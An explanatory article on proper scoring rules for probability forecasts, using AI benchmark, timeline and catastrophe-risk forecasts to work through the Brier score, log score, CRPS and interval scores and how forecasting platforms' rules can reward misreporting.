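# Scoring Whole Probability Distributions: Forecasts of AI Timelines and Catastrophe Risk

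## What a probability forecast is and what makes a score proper

A probability forecast states how likely each possible outcome of an uncertain event is, whereas an ordinary prediction names a single outcome. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use probability forecasts to estimate when a system with some stated ability will arrive, what the best score on a test of AI ability will be by a given date, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a number, so that forecasters can be compared. The first scoring rules were developed for weather forecasting in the 1950s. The same mathematics applies to AI, but forecasters of human-level AI may wait decades for an outcome to score, while weather forecasters get one every day.

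### The forms a forecast takes

The fullest form of probability forecast is a predictive distribution, which spreads probability over every possible outcome. Suppose the question is what percentage of a new set of mathematics problems the best AI system will solve by the end of next year. A forecaster, Ana, puts 10% of her probability between 20 and 40, 40% between 40 and 50, 40% between 50 and 70, and 10% between 70 and 100. She spreads the probability evenly within each band. Drawn as a histogram, her forecast has a low block, a tall narrow one, one half as tall and twice as wide, and a long flat one.

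The height of the skyline at any point is the density, the probability per unit of outcome. Ana's density is 4% per point between 40 and 50 and 2% per point between 50 and 70. Probability is the area under the skyline, so these two blocks each hold 40% even though their heights differ. Adding up the area from left to right gives the cumulative distribution, the probability that the outcome is at most a given value. Ana's rises from zero at 20 to 10% at 40, 50% at 50, 90% at 70 and 100% at 100. A quantile is the value at which the cumulative distribution reaches a given probability. Ana's 10% quantile is 40, her 50% quantile (the median) is 50 and her 90% quantile is 70. Her 80% interval runs from 40 to 70.

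A chart of an arrival-date forecast has calendar years along the bottom instead of percentages. The event may happen after the last year on the chart, or never, so the forecast must put some probability beyond the right-hand edge. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asks forecasters how much probability lies beyond each edge of the range. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that an outcome outside the range counts as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

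Surveys often collect only a few quantiles of the distribution, typically the 10%, 50% and 90%. Ana would answer 40, 50 and 70, and anyone scoring her whole distribution would have to guess the rest of it. The simplest forecast is the probability of one event. Asked whether the score will pass 90, Ana would say about 3%. The forum post *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* discusses a prize contest based on three such probabilities. The first two are that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do) exists by January 1, 2043, and that it exists by January 1, 2100. The third is that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or forfeits most of its future. The two dates are points on one cumulative distribution over arrival years, so anyone who gives 2100 a lower probability than 2043 has contradicted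 herself. The catastrophe forecast is a single probability that isn't part of a larger distribution.

Grading only a distribution's median ignores how the forecaster spread probability around it. Another forecaster, Ben, spreads his probability evenly from 0 to 100, so his median is also 50. He gives a score above 90 a probability of 10%, three times Ana's, and a score below 20 a probability of 20%, where Ana gives it none. If the best system then solves 95% of the problems, both medians miss by 45 points, and a grader who looks only at medians rates the forecasts equally, though Ben gave scores that high much more probability. If the system solves 50%, the grader again rates them equally, though Ana put far more of her probability near 50. The median leaves out most of what a planner who cares mainly about extremes needs from a forecast.

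### Proper and strictly proper

A score for the whole distribution is useful only if forecasters cannot improve it by saying something they don't believe. Let Q be what a forecaster believes and P what she reports, and let S(P, Q) be the penalty she expects, that is, the average of her penalty over all outcomes, each weighted by her own belief Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P, so that no report has a better expected score than the truth as she sees it. It is strictly proper if every report other than Q does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the aim to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and the first clear statement of the concept to John McCarthy in 1956, better known for designing the programming language Lisp. (They write scores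 as penalties. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, which changes nothing of substance.)

A score can be proper without being strictly proper. Scoring a distribution by the distance between its median and the outcome is proper, because forecasters minimise their expected distance by reporting their true median. It isn't strictly proper, because Ana would expect the same score if she submitted Ben's flat distribution instead of her own.

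For a single event, Brier's own rule does better. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't; the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and that number, and lower is better. Someone who believes the event has probability p and reports q expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). It is negative when q is below p, zero at q = p and positive when q is above p, so a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting her true belief. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. The expected penalty can also be written as p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so a false report raises it by the square of the distance between the report and the belief. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25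 if she reports 50%, and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

The naive rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, with higher scores better, rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports q, her expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. She averages 0.58 if she reports her true belief and 0.70 if she reports 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, presents the same result as an exercise on absolute error, where a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 1 when her belief exceeds one half and 0 when it is below one half. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. A report of 5% averages 0.80 under the naive rule, while the honest report of 17% averages only 0.72. Under the log score (the natural logarithm of the probability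 given to what happened), the honest report does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

The same notes interpret properness in terms of honesty and accuracy. A forecaster expects a worse score if she reports probabilities that differ from her beliefs. Over a long run of similar events, a forecaster who has the probability right also gets a better average score than one who has it wrong, even if the other is sincere. Strictly proper rules for whole distributions, such as the log score applied to a density and the continuous ranked probability score, keep both properties for forecasts of quantities and dates.

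### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events she calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Coverage is the equivalent measure for intervals: the share that contain the true value. If only 60% of her 80% intervals contain the true value, they are too narrow and she is overconfident. She is also overconfident if events she calls 95% likely happen only 80% of the time.

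Neither calibration nor coverage is worth much alone. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Coverage is even easier to fake. A forecaster can get 80% coverage by making four out of five intervals so wide that they always contain the true value and the fifth so narrow that it never does. Both forecasters lack sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of the outcome.

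A proper score puts the two together, and for the Brier score the bookkeeping is exact. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sorts forecasts into groups by stated probability and splits the average score into three parts. With lower scores better, it equals the uncertainty in the questions, f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened; minus the resolution, which measures how far the frequencies in the groups differ from f; plus the calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probability and frequency in each group. For a calibrated forecaster resolution is simply how far her probabilities stray from f, which is sharpness by another name. Suppose there are 100 questions and half of them resolve yes:

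| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% on fifty questions (40 happen), 20% on the other fifty (10 happen) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% on the same two groups | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Overconfidence worsens the bottom-row forecaster's score by 0.04, but she still beats the calibrated but noncommittal forecaster in the top row because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster can therefore be overconfident and still have a decent score and make useful forecasts.

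Real records show the same mixture. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, logged 2,850 predictions by its staff, 743 of which had come due when it reported on them. It found that the predictions were reasonably calibrated, except for those at 90% and above, which were overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for assigning 50% to every prediction. Open Philanthropy attributed this modest gain mostly to calibration and saw more room to improve on resolution.

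### Why scores need many questions

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Metaculus gives the example of someone who believes an event is 80% likely. On the Metaculus scale, where higher is better, she scores +68 if she reports 80% and the event happens, and +99 if she reports 99%. If the event doesn't happen, she scores −132 for reporting 80% and −564 for reporting 99%. Exaggerating therefore lowers her expected score from +28 to −34, even though it would usually put her higher on the leaderboard after one question.

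Luck can give an exaggerating forecaster a better average Brier score than an honest one, but this becomes less likely as the number of questions grows. Suppose each event in an unrelated series has a true probability of 80%, and one forecaster says 80% every time while another says 100%. The exaggerator has an 80% chance of leading after one question, an 11% chance after ten (with a 27% chance of a tie), and about a 2% chance after fifty. Always saying 100% is a large error, and two good forecasters a few points apart take far longer to separate. Related questions also provide less information. If one surprising year pushes up every AI benchmark at once, twenty benchmark questions may carry only as much information as three or four unrelated ones. Metaculus lowers the weight of questions in a tournament when it judges them highly correlated.

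Average scores compare people fairly only when they answered the same questions. MacKay points out that in a place where it rains one day in ten, quoting the historical frequency already scores 0.09, so a low score there may reflect weather that is easy to predict. Forecasters who choose their own questions can exploit this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Scoring people relative to others on the same question partly fixes this. Different proper scores can also rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even after infinitely many outcomes, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, so whoever picks the score is deciding which errors matter.

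### Prizes and rankings

Properness assumes that forecasters want the best expected score, but many want to win instead. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest case, in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, another believes 90%, and the better score wins a single prize. If both report honestly, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her own estimate of her chance of winning to 80%. The winner of a 2017 basketball-forecasting contest on the data-science site Kaggle told the organisers that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

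The problem gets worse with more forecasters. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that when enough forecasters share the same belief and compete for one prize, they all report only 0% or 100% in equilibrium. The share reporting 100% roughly matches the shared belief, so if everyone thinks an event is 70% likely, about 70% of them report 100% and about 30% report 0%. The average report is therefore close to the shared belief, but no individual report shows what the forecaster believes.

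Witkowski and colleagues also show that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better proper score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize. This restores the incentive to be honest, but the prize sometimes goes to a worse forecaster. If the contest runs one lottery per question and rewards whoever wins the most lotteries, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of questions grows.

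Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament under the scoring rule then used by Metaculus, a platform that supplies AI forecasts. A forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others on five questions. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random draw. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains are probably slight overestimates, because they are the best results from many distortions tried. After roughly ten questions, the incentive to distort any one forecast had mostly disappeared.

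Their more serious finding was that GJ Open, the public site of the forecasting company Good Judgment, used a score that was improper even without a prize. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by the share of the question's life on which she had a forecast standing. A question that closed early counted as much as one that ran its full course. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen by then, the question is certain to resolve "no" after a year. Those two weeks determine the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't. A forecaster who reports q for the two weeks and zero afterwards expects a score of 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when q is 74%, so she does best by reporting 74% even though she believes 10%. Questions that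 ask whether something will happen before a given date have this structure, and many AI questions are of this kind.

In late 2023 Metaculus announced new scores designed to be proper. It gives a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, which removes the distortion that Sempere and Lawsen found at GJ Open. Since March 2024 it has also divided tournament money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed score, an arrangement it describes as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. In a short tournament, forecasters still have some incentive to take risks, because squaring makes an even chance of 0 or 200 points worth about twice as much as a certain 100. Forecasters also still benefit from ranking highly, because Metaculus uses leaderboard performance in selecting professional forecasters, according to *Peer Feedback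 and Forecast Revision* (2025).

GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, still describes multiplying by the participation rate and mentions no correction for early closing. GJ Open also adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those used here. The 2021 paper also criticised CSET-Foretell, a Georgetown University platform. That platform had two successors, the last of which was run by RAND and is now closed, with a read-only archive.

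GJ Open's rule matters for AI forecasts because Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, generalists chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, from the site's top 2%. The company told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during the US government tournament where the original team became known, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Its in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that the flaw could have given the team an advantage of 10% to 20%, well short of the 35% to 72% by which Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the other research teams. The flaw probably made the selection of superforecasters noisier than necessary, but the selection doesn't look like an artefact of the flaw.

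Even when a scoring rule is proper and its scores are properly averaged, a forecaster's impatience can distort the forecast. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game. Alice can win the series in the next game, while Bob needs two more, so a forecaster who cares more about early rewards gives extra weight to the outcomes in which Alice wins and reports too high a probability for her. Weighting outcomes unequally is enough to make any strictly proper score improper. One leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell admitted to something similar on a question about an antitrust suit against a large technology company. A "yes" would bring him points soon, but a "no" would take about five years, and by then "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". A question that asks whether some AI milestone will arrive by 2040 has the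 same asymmetry, because a "yes" can be scored as soon as the milestone arrives, while a "no" can't be scored until 2040.

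## How the log score, the CRPS and the interval score grade a distribution

Three proper scoring rules are common for forecasts of a quantity such as a benchmark result. The log score depends on the density at the outcome, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on the whole cumulative distribution, and the interval score on the two ends of a stated interval.

The same example illustrates all three scoring rules. Forecasters A and B both use a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, centred on 50 to predict the best score on a benchmark. A's standard deviation is 5 points, so she puts about two-thirds of her probability between 45 and 55. B's is 15 points, so he puts about two-thirds of his between 35 and 65. The example covers two possible outcomes, first that the best system scores 75 and then that it scores 52.

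### The log score

If p is the forecaster's density and y is the outcome, the log score is

ln p(y),

and higher is better. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ this works out to

−ln σ − ½ ln(2π) − (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term penalizes spread, the second is a constant of about −0.92, and the third penalizes the distance between mean and outcome, measured in standard deviations. A result of 75 is five standard deviations from A's mean, so she scores −1.61 − 0.92 − 12.50, or about −15.0. It is only 1.67 standard deviations from B's mean, so he scores −2.71 − 0.92 − 1.39, or about −5.0. If the result is 52, the distance penalty is close to zero for both, and A scores −2.6 to B's −3.6 because her penalty for spread is smaller.

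The difference between two log scores is easier to interpret than a single score, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. B's lead of 10.0 nats at 75 means his density there was about 22,000 times A's, and A's lead of 1.0 nat at 52 means hers was 2.8 times his. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that this difference is also the log of the Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. Someone who initially thought A's and B's distributions equally likely to be right should, after seeing 75, favour B's by about 22,000 to one.

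Forecasters can inflate the log score of a density when only certain results are possible. A benchmark of 50 problems, each marked right or wrong, can only yield even-numbered percentages. A forecaster who concentrates her density in narrow spikes at 50, 52, 54 and so on can raise her log score as high as she likes by narrowing the spikes, without knowing anything more about AI. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a forecasting challenge in 2005. A tournament organiser can avoid it by scoring the probability of each possible result instead of the density, or by using the CRPS.

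### The continuous ranked probability score

A cumulative distribution F contains a forecast for every question of the form "will the outcome be at most t?" The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these forecasts:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} equals 1 if the outcome is at most t and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Take the threshold 60 when the outcome is 75. A gave a probability of 97.7% that the result would be at most 60, and B gave 74.8%. Both were wrong, and their Brier scores at that threshold are 0.96 and 0.56. Repeating this at every threshold and adding up the results gives 22.2 for A and 17.1 for B. The answer is in benchmark points, because the sum runs over a range of points.

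Nobody has to do the sum by hand for a normal distribution. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and cumulative distribution of a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Gneiting and Raftery give

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

They also give a second form, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and shows more plainly what is going on:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

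Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which measures the forecast's spread. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all her probability on her median.

When the outcome is 75, the average distance from it is 25.0 for A and 25.6 for B, so A is slightly better on the first term alone. Subtracting the deduction for spread, 2.8 for A and 8.5 for B, leaves 22.2 for A and 17.1 for B, so B has the better score. When the outcome is 52, the same subtraction gives 4.3 − 2.8 = 1.5 for A and 12.1 − 8.5 = 3.6 for B.

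For a forecast that names one value with certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare distributions with single-value predictions. A forecaster who said "50" would score 25 if the result was 75 and 2 if it was 52. A scores better than this forecaster both times. B scores much better at 75 but worse at 52, because much of B's probability was far from 52, even though B's median was close to it.

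### The interval score and the weighted interval score

Many forecasters state only an interval. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if the outcome falls below l,
(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if it falls above u,

and just the width, u − l, if the interval contains the outcome. Lower is better, and the units are again those of the quantity. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each point by which the outcome misses costs 20.

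A's 90% interval runs from 41.8 to 58.2. A result of 75 lies 16.8 points above it, so she scores 16.4 for width plus 335.5 for the miss, or about 352. B's interval runs from 25.3 to 74.7. The same result lies only a third of a point above it, so he scores 49.3 plus 6.5, or about 56. A result of 52 falls inside both intervals, so each forecaster's score is the width of the interval, 16.4 for A and 49.3 for B.

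The factor 2/α makes the interval score proper. If a forecaster raises the upper end of her interval by one unit, the extra width adds 1 to her penalty, but the penalty falls by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance when she thinks the chance of an outcome above the interval is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so she gets her best expected score by reporting her true 5% and 95% quantiles.

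The interval score can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in coverage or average width. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series that was easier to predict at some times than others, and compared three ways of setting a 95% interval. The first used the correct quantiles each time, the second used the same interval throughout, and the third minimised average width while keeping the right coverage. All three intervals contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The third method had the smallest average width, 3.79 against 4.00 for the correct quantiles, because it shrank its interval to a single point when the series was hardest to predict. Its average interval score was 10.64, which was worse than the 9.55 for the correct quantiles but better than the 16.09 for the constant interval.

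One interval says nothing about the shape of the distribution between its ends or beyond them. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median m. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for K intervals as

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. The rule is proper for any non-negative weights. Bracher and colleagues chose these because, with many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS then comes close to the CRPS. They wrote for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States as a median and 11 intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in that field.

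The WIS suits surveys that ask only for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, because it requires no guess about the rest of the distribution. A's three quantiles are 43.6, 50 and 56.4. If the result is 75, her 80% interval score is 198.7 and her WIS is (12.5 + 19.9)/1.5, or 21.6. Her CRPS, which uses the entire curve, is 22.2.

| | A, result 75 | B, result 75 | A, result 52 | B, result 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
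| Log score (higher is better) | −15.0 | −5.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 22.2 | 17.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 90% interval score (lower is better) | 352 | 56 | 16 | 49 |
| WIS from three quantiles (lower is better) | 21.6 | 14.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

### Should a near miss count?

All the rules put B ahead at 75 and A ahead at 52, but they differ greatly in how much weight they give each result. Suppose A and B each repeat their forecast for six benchmarks, and five of the results are 52 and one is 75. B has the better average log score, −3.9 against −4.7, but A has the better average CRPS, 4.9 against 5.9, even though both rules are strictly proper. A had put the chance of a result as high as 75 at about one in 3.5 million. Under the log score that error outweighs five good forecasts, while under the CRPS it counts as a miss of about 20 points, which three good forecasts are enough to offset.

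Much of the disagreement comes from locality. A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome. Suppose two forecasters each spread 10% of their probability evenly between 70 and 80. The first spreads the other 90% evenly between 60 and 70, and the second spreads it evenly between 10 and 20. If the outcome is 75, both have a density of 1% per point at that value, so both get a log score of −4.6. Their CRPS values are 7.0 and 47.5. Because the log score is local, it gives the first forecaster no credit for placing the rest of her probability closer to the outcome.

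The statistician J. M. Bernardo wrote in 1979 that, in judging a scientist's conclusions, "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value" should count. He also proved that, under mild conditions, every proper score that depends only on the density at the outcome is a version of the log score. His premise therefore leads to the log score. *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) describes other local rules, but these also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome.

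Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, supports locality with an example that counts against the CRPS. Du compares two forecasts with the same two-humped shape but different centres. To apply this to a benchmark score, suppose forecaster C puts half her probability between 35 and 45 and half between 55 and 65, perhaps because she thinks the score depends on whether a new training method works. Forecaster D puts half of his between 45 and 55 and half between 65 and 75. The result is 50. D gave that score a density of 5% per point and C gave it zero, yet C has the better CRPS, 4.2 against 5.4. For any forecast, the CRPS is best (lowest) when the outcome falls on the median, even if the forecaster thought a result near the median impossible. Du concludes that it is wrong to describe the CRPS as giving credit for high probability near the outcome.

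Moving probability closer to the outcome without crossing it always improves the CRPS. D has the worse CRPS because half of his probability lies about 20 points from the outcome, while all of C's lies within 15. Someone who had to prepare for a single number would have lost less by listening to C, but anyone who wanted to know which forecaster understood the situation should prefer D, because C had ruled out what happened.

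This distinction goes back to Robert Winkler, who argued that local rules suit problems of inference and that sensitivity to distance is reasonable in many decisions. Bracher and colleagues illustrate the second point with two forecasts of the hospital beds patients will need. The first has a mean of 60 beds and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. Patients end up needing 190. The log score narrowly favours the first forecast, −9.37 to −9.69, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, favours the second, 87.8 to 103.9. A hospital preparing for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful, though both left the hospital far short of 190.

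Still, a score that is sensitive to distance may not match any decision-maker's losses. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) points out that forecasters adopted the usual WIS weights because those weights reproduce the CRPS, not because they fit a public health decision. The CRPS penalizes a forecast that is ten points too high as much as one that is ten points too low, though one of these errors may matter more to a planner. Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that the log score may be more appropriate where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

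### How often the rules disagree

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) notes that, in the long run, proper rules differ only in how they rank imperfect forecasts. In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, Machete (2011) finds no generally accepted way to choose between the rules, but he shows that the log score tends to favour forecasts that overstate uncertainty.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares scoring rules on five invented forecasters whose correct ranking is partly known in advance. Three make the best possible use of increasing amounts of information. The other two have the most information but misreport it, one as a pessimist and one as an optimist. The log score and the CRPS both recover the known part of the ranking, but the naive rule that scores a forecast by its density at the outcome ranks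 the pessimist first.

When the rules score real forecasts, for which nobody knows the true distribution, they often agree, but not always. Ehm and Gneiting compared two methods of forecasting temperature on 23,691 cases, and the same method did slightly better under all five proper scores they tried, three of them local and two non-local. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 models from the 2016/17 season of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting contest. The log score, the CRPS and the WIS all picked the same three best models. Two other models did well on the CRPS but extremely badly on the log score, because their central forecasts were good but they gave too little probability to extreme results.

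Gneiting and Raftery show how large the effect can be when someone uses a score to tune a forecast. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure whose stated spread was too small and looked for the best factor to multiply it by. Under both proper rules the best factor widened the spread, though by different amounts, with the average log score best at 2.41 and the average CRPS at 1.62. The naive density rule, which is improper, was best at 0.05, which would have removed nearly all the stated uncertainty.

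Reporting both kinds of score makes sense for AI forecasts, because surprises have been frequent and questions are few. If A leads on the CRPS and B leads on the log score, readers learn that A was usually closer but had considered at least one of the actual results nearly impossible.

### Comparing scores across questions

The CRPS and both interval scores are in the units of the quantity being forecast, so a score on one question is easy to interpret, but an average over different questions is not. Suppose a tournament has a benchmark question on which forecasters typically score 5 points, and a revenue question on which they typically score $3 billion. If the organisers record revenue in millions, the typical revenue score is 3,000 and the benchmark question has almost no influence on the ranking. If they record it in billions, the typical revenue score is 3 and the benchmark question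 has more influence than the revenue question.

The CRPS gives more weight to more uncertain quantities, even when all of them are in the same unit. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, consider two quantities, one with a true standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 1. The CRPS penalizes an error of the same size, relative to the standard deviation, ten times as much on the second. Whoever forecasts the second quantity better will therefore probably have the better overall CRPS, even if she is much worse on the first. The log score penalizes the two errors equally.

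Users sometimes want the heavier weight. Bracher and colleagues think a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur should receive a larger penalty than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur. The heavier weight is less justified in a tournament meant to measure general skill at forecasting AI, where the most uncertain questions could determine the result.

The obvious remedy is to divide each score by something, and the choice of divisor determines whether the score stays proper. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance, such as the quantity's historical spread, keeps it proper. Subtracting the score of a reference forecast that the forecaster can't influence also keeps it proper, because nothing she reports can change the amount subtracted. Dividing by the reference forecast's score can make the result improper, because that score depends on the outcome.

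A single event shows the damage. Suppose the reference forecast is 20%, which earns a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecaster also believes 20%, and the organisers divide her Brier score by the reference's. If she reports q, she expects

0.2(1 − q)²/0.64 + 0.8q²/0.04,

which is lowest when q is about 1.5%. An error now counts sixteen times as much when the event doesn't happen, so she does best to report a probability far below her belief. Skill scores, which weather forecasters use to express improvement over a reference as a fraction, divide one average by another, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper too. For the Brier score, at least, the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

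Bolin and Wallin offer a version of the CRPS that does the standardising itself and remains proper. With the sign turned so that lower is better, their scaled CRPS is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the miss in units of the forecaster's stated spread. Alone, it would reward her for overstating that spread, so the second term penalizes her for doing so. At 75, A scores 5.3 and B 2.9; at 52, A scores 1.6 and B 2.1.

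The log score needs no such correction when everyone has answered the same questions. If the benchmark's results are recorded as fractions from 0 to 1 instead of percentages, every density becomes 100 times as large and every log score rises by 4.6. A's score at 75 goes from −15.0 to −10.4 and B's from −5.0 to −0.4, so B still leads by 10.0 nats. Raw log scores are not comparable between people who answered different questions, since someone could gain 4.6 nats a question just by choosing those recorded as fractions.

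Du proves that the difference between two forecasts' log scores stays the same under any smooth one-to-one change of scale, even one that stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Such a change multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when one log score is subtracted from the other. The CRPS, however, can rank two forecasts differently after such a change. In Du's example, for certain outcomes, one forecast of wind speed beats another on the CRPS but loses when both are restated as wind power, which varies with the cube of speed.

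Forecasts of fast-growing quantities in AI face the same difficulty. Suppose a company's revenue turns out to be $20 billion, and one forecaster had said exactly $10 billion and another exactly $35 billion. In dollars, the first missed by 10 billion and the second by 15 billion, so the first has the better CRPS. In doublings, the first missed by 1.0 and the second by 0.8, so the second has the better CRPS. Organisers using the CRPS for such a question should therefore choose between dollars and doublings before the forecasts come in.

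## How scores respond to errors of location, spread and skew

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but every real forecast is wrong somewhere, and the rules differ in which errors they penalise more. To compare them, we suppose that outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a forecaster reports a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The penalty for her error is the amount by which it worsens her expected score. Distances are measured in standard deviations of the true distribution, so if a benchmark result has a true standard deviation of 8 points, a shift of 1 means 8 points.

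### Errors of location

The average squared distance between the outcome and her mean is 1 + μ². Putting that into the log score of a normal distribution, and comparing the result with an honest forecaster's score, gives a cost of

ln σ + (1 + μ²)/(2σ²) − ½.

Under the CRPS, the cost is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the true one, added up over every threshold. It can also be written as

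E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| − ½E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are draws from the forecast and Y and Y′ are draws from the truth.

If she has the right spread (σ = 1), the log cost is μ²/2 and the CRPS cost is

μ(2Φ(μ/√2) − 1) − (2/√π)(1 − e^(−μ²/4)).

A shift of one standard deviation therefore carries a penalty of 0.5 nats under the log score and 0.27 under the CRPS. The penalties rise to 2.0 and 0.97 for a shift of two standard deviations, and to 4.5 and 1.89 for a shift of three. The log penalty grows with the square of the shift, while the CRPS penalty soon grows roughly in proportion to it. Under either rule, the penalty is the same whether she was too high or too low, because the normal curve is symmetric.

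### Errors of spread

Now suppose her mean is right and her spread is wrong. The log cost becomes ln σ + 1/(2σ²) − ½. For the CRPS, X − Y is normal with standard deviation √(1 + σ²), and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The cost becomes

[√(2(1 + σ²)) − (1 + σ)]/√π.

Halving the standard deviation worsens the log score by 0.81 nats and doubling it worsens the score by 0.32, so the log score penalizes overconfidence more. The CRPS penalizes underconfidence more, since it worsens by 0.046 when the standard deviation is halved and by 0.092 when it is doubled.

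Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that this reversal follows from two properties of the CRPS. The penalty is symmetric, so forecasting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 gets the same penalty as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. It also scales with the unit, so halving every quantity halves the penalty. Halving both numbers in the second case shows that forecasting ½ when the truth is 1 gets half the penalty of forecasting 2. The same argument applies to any shape with a finite mean, not just the normal curve, so a forecast that is too wide by some factor always gets a larger penalty than one that is too narrow by the same factor.

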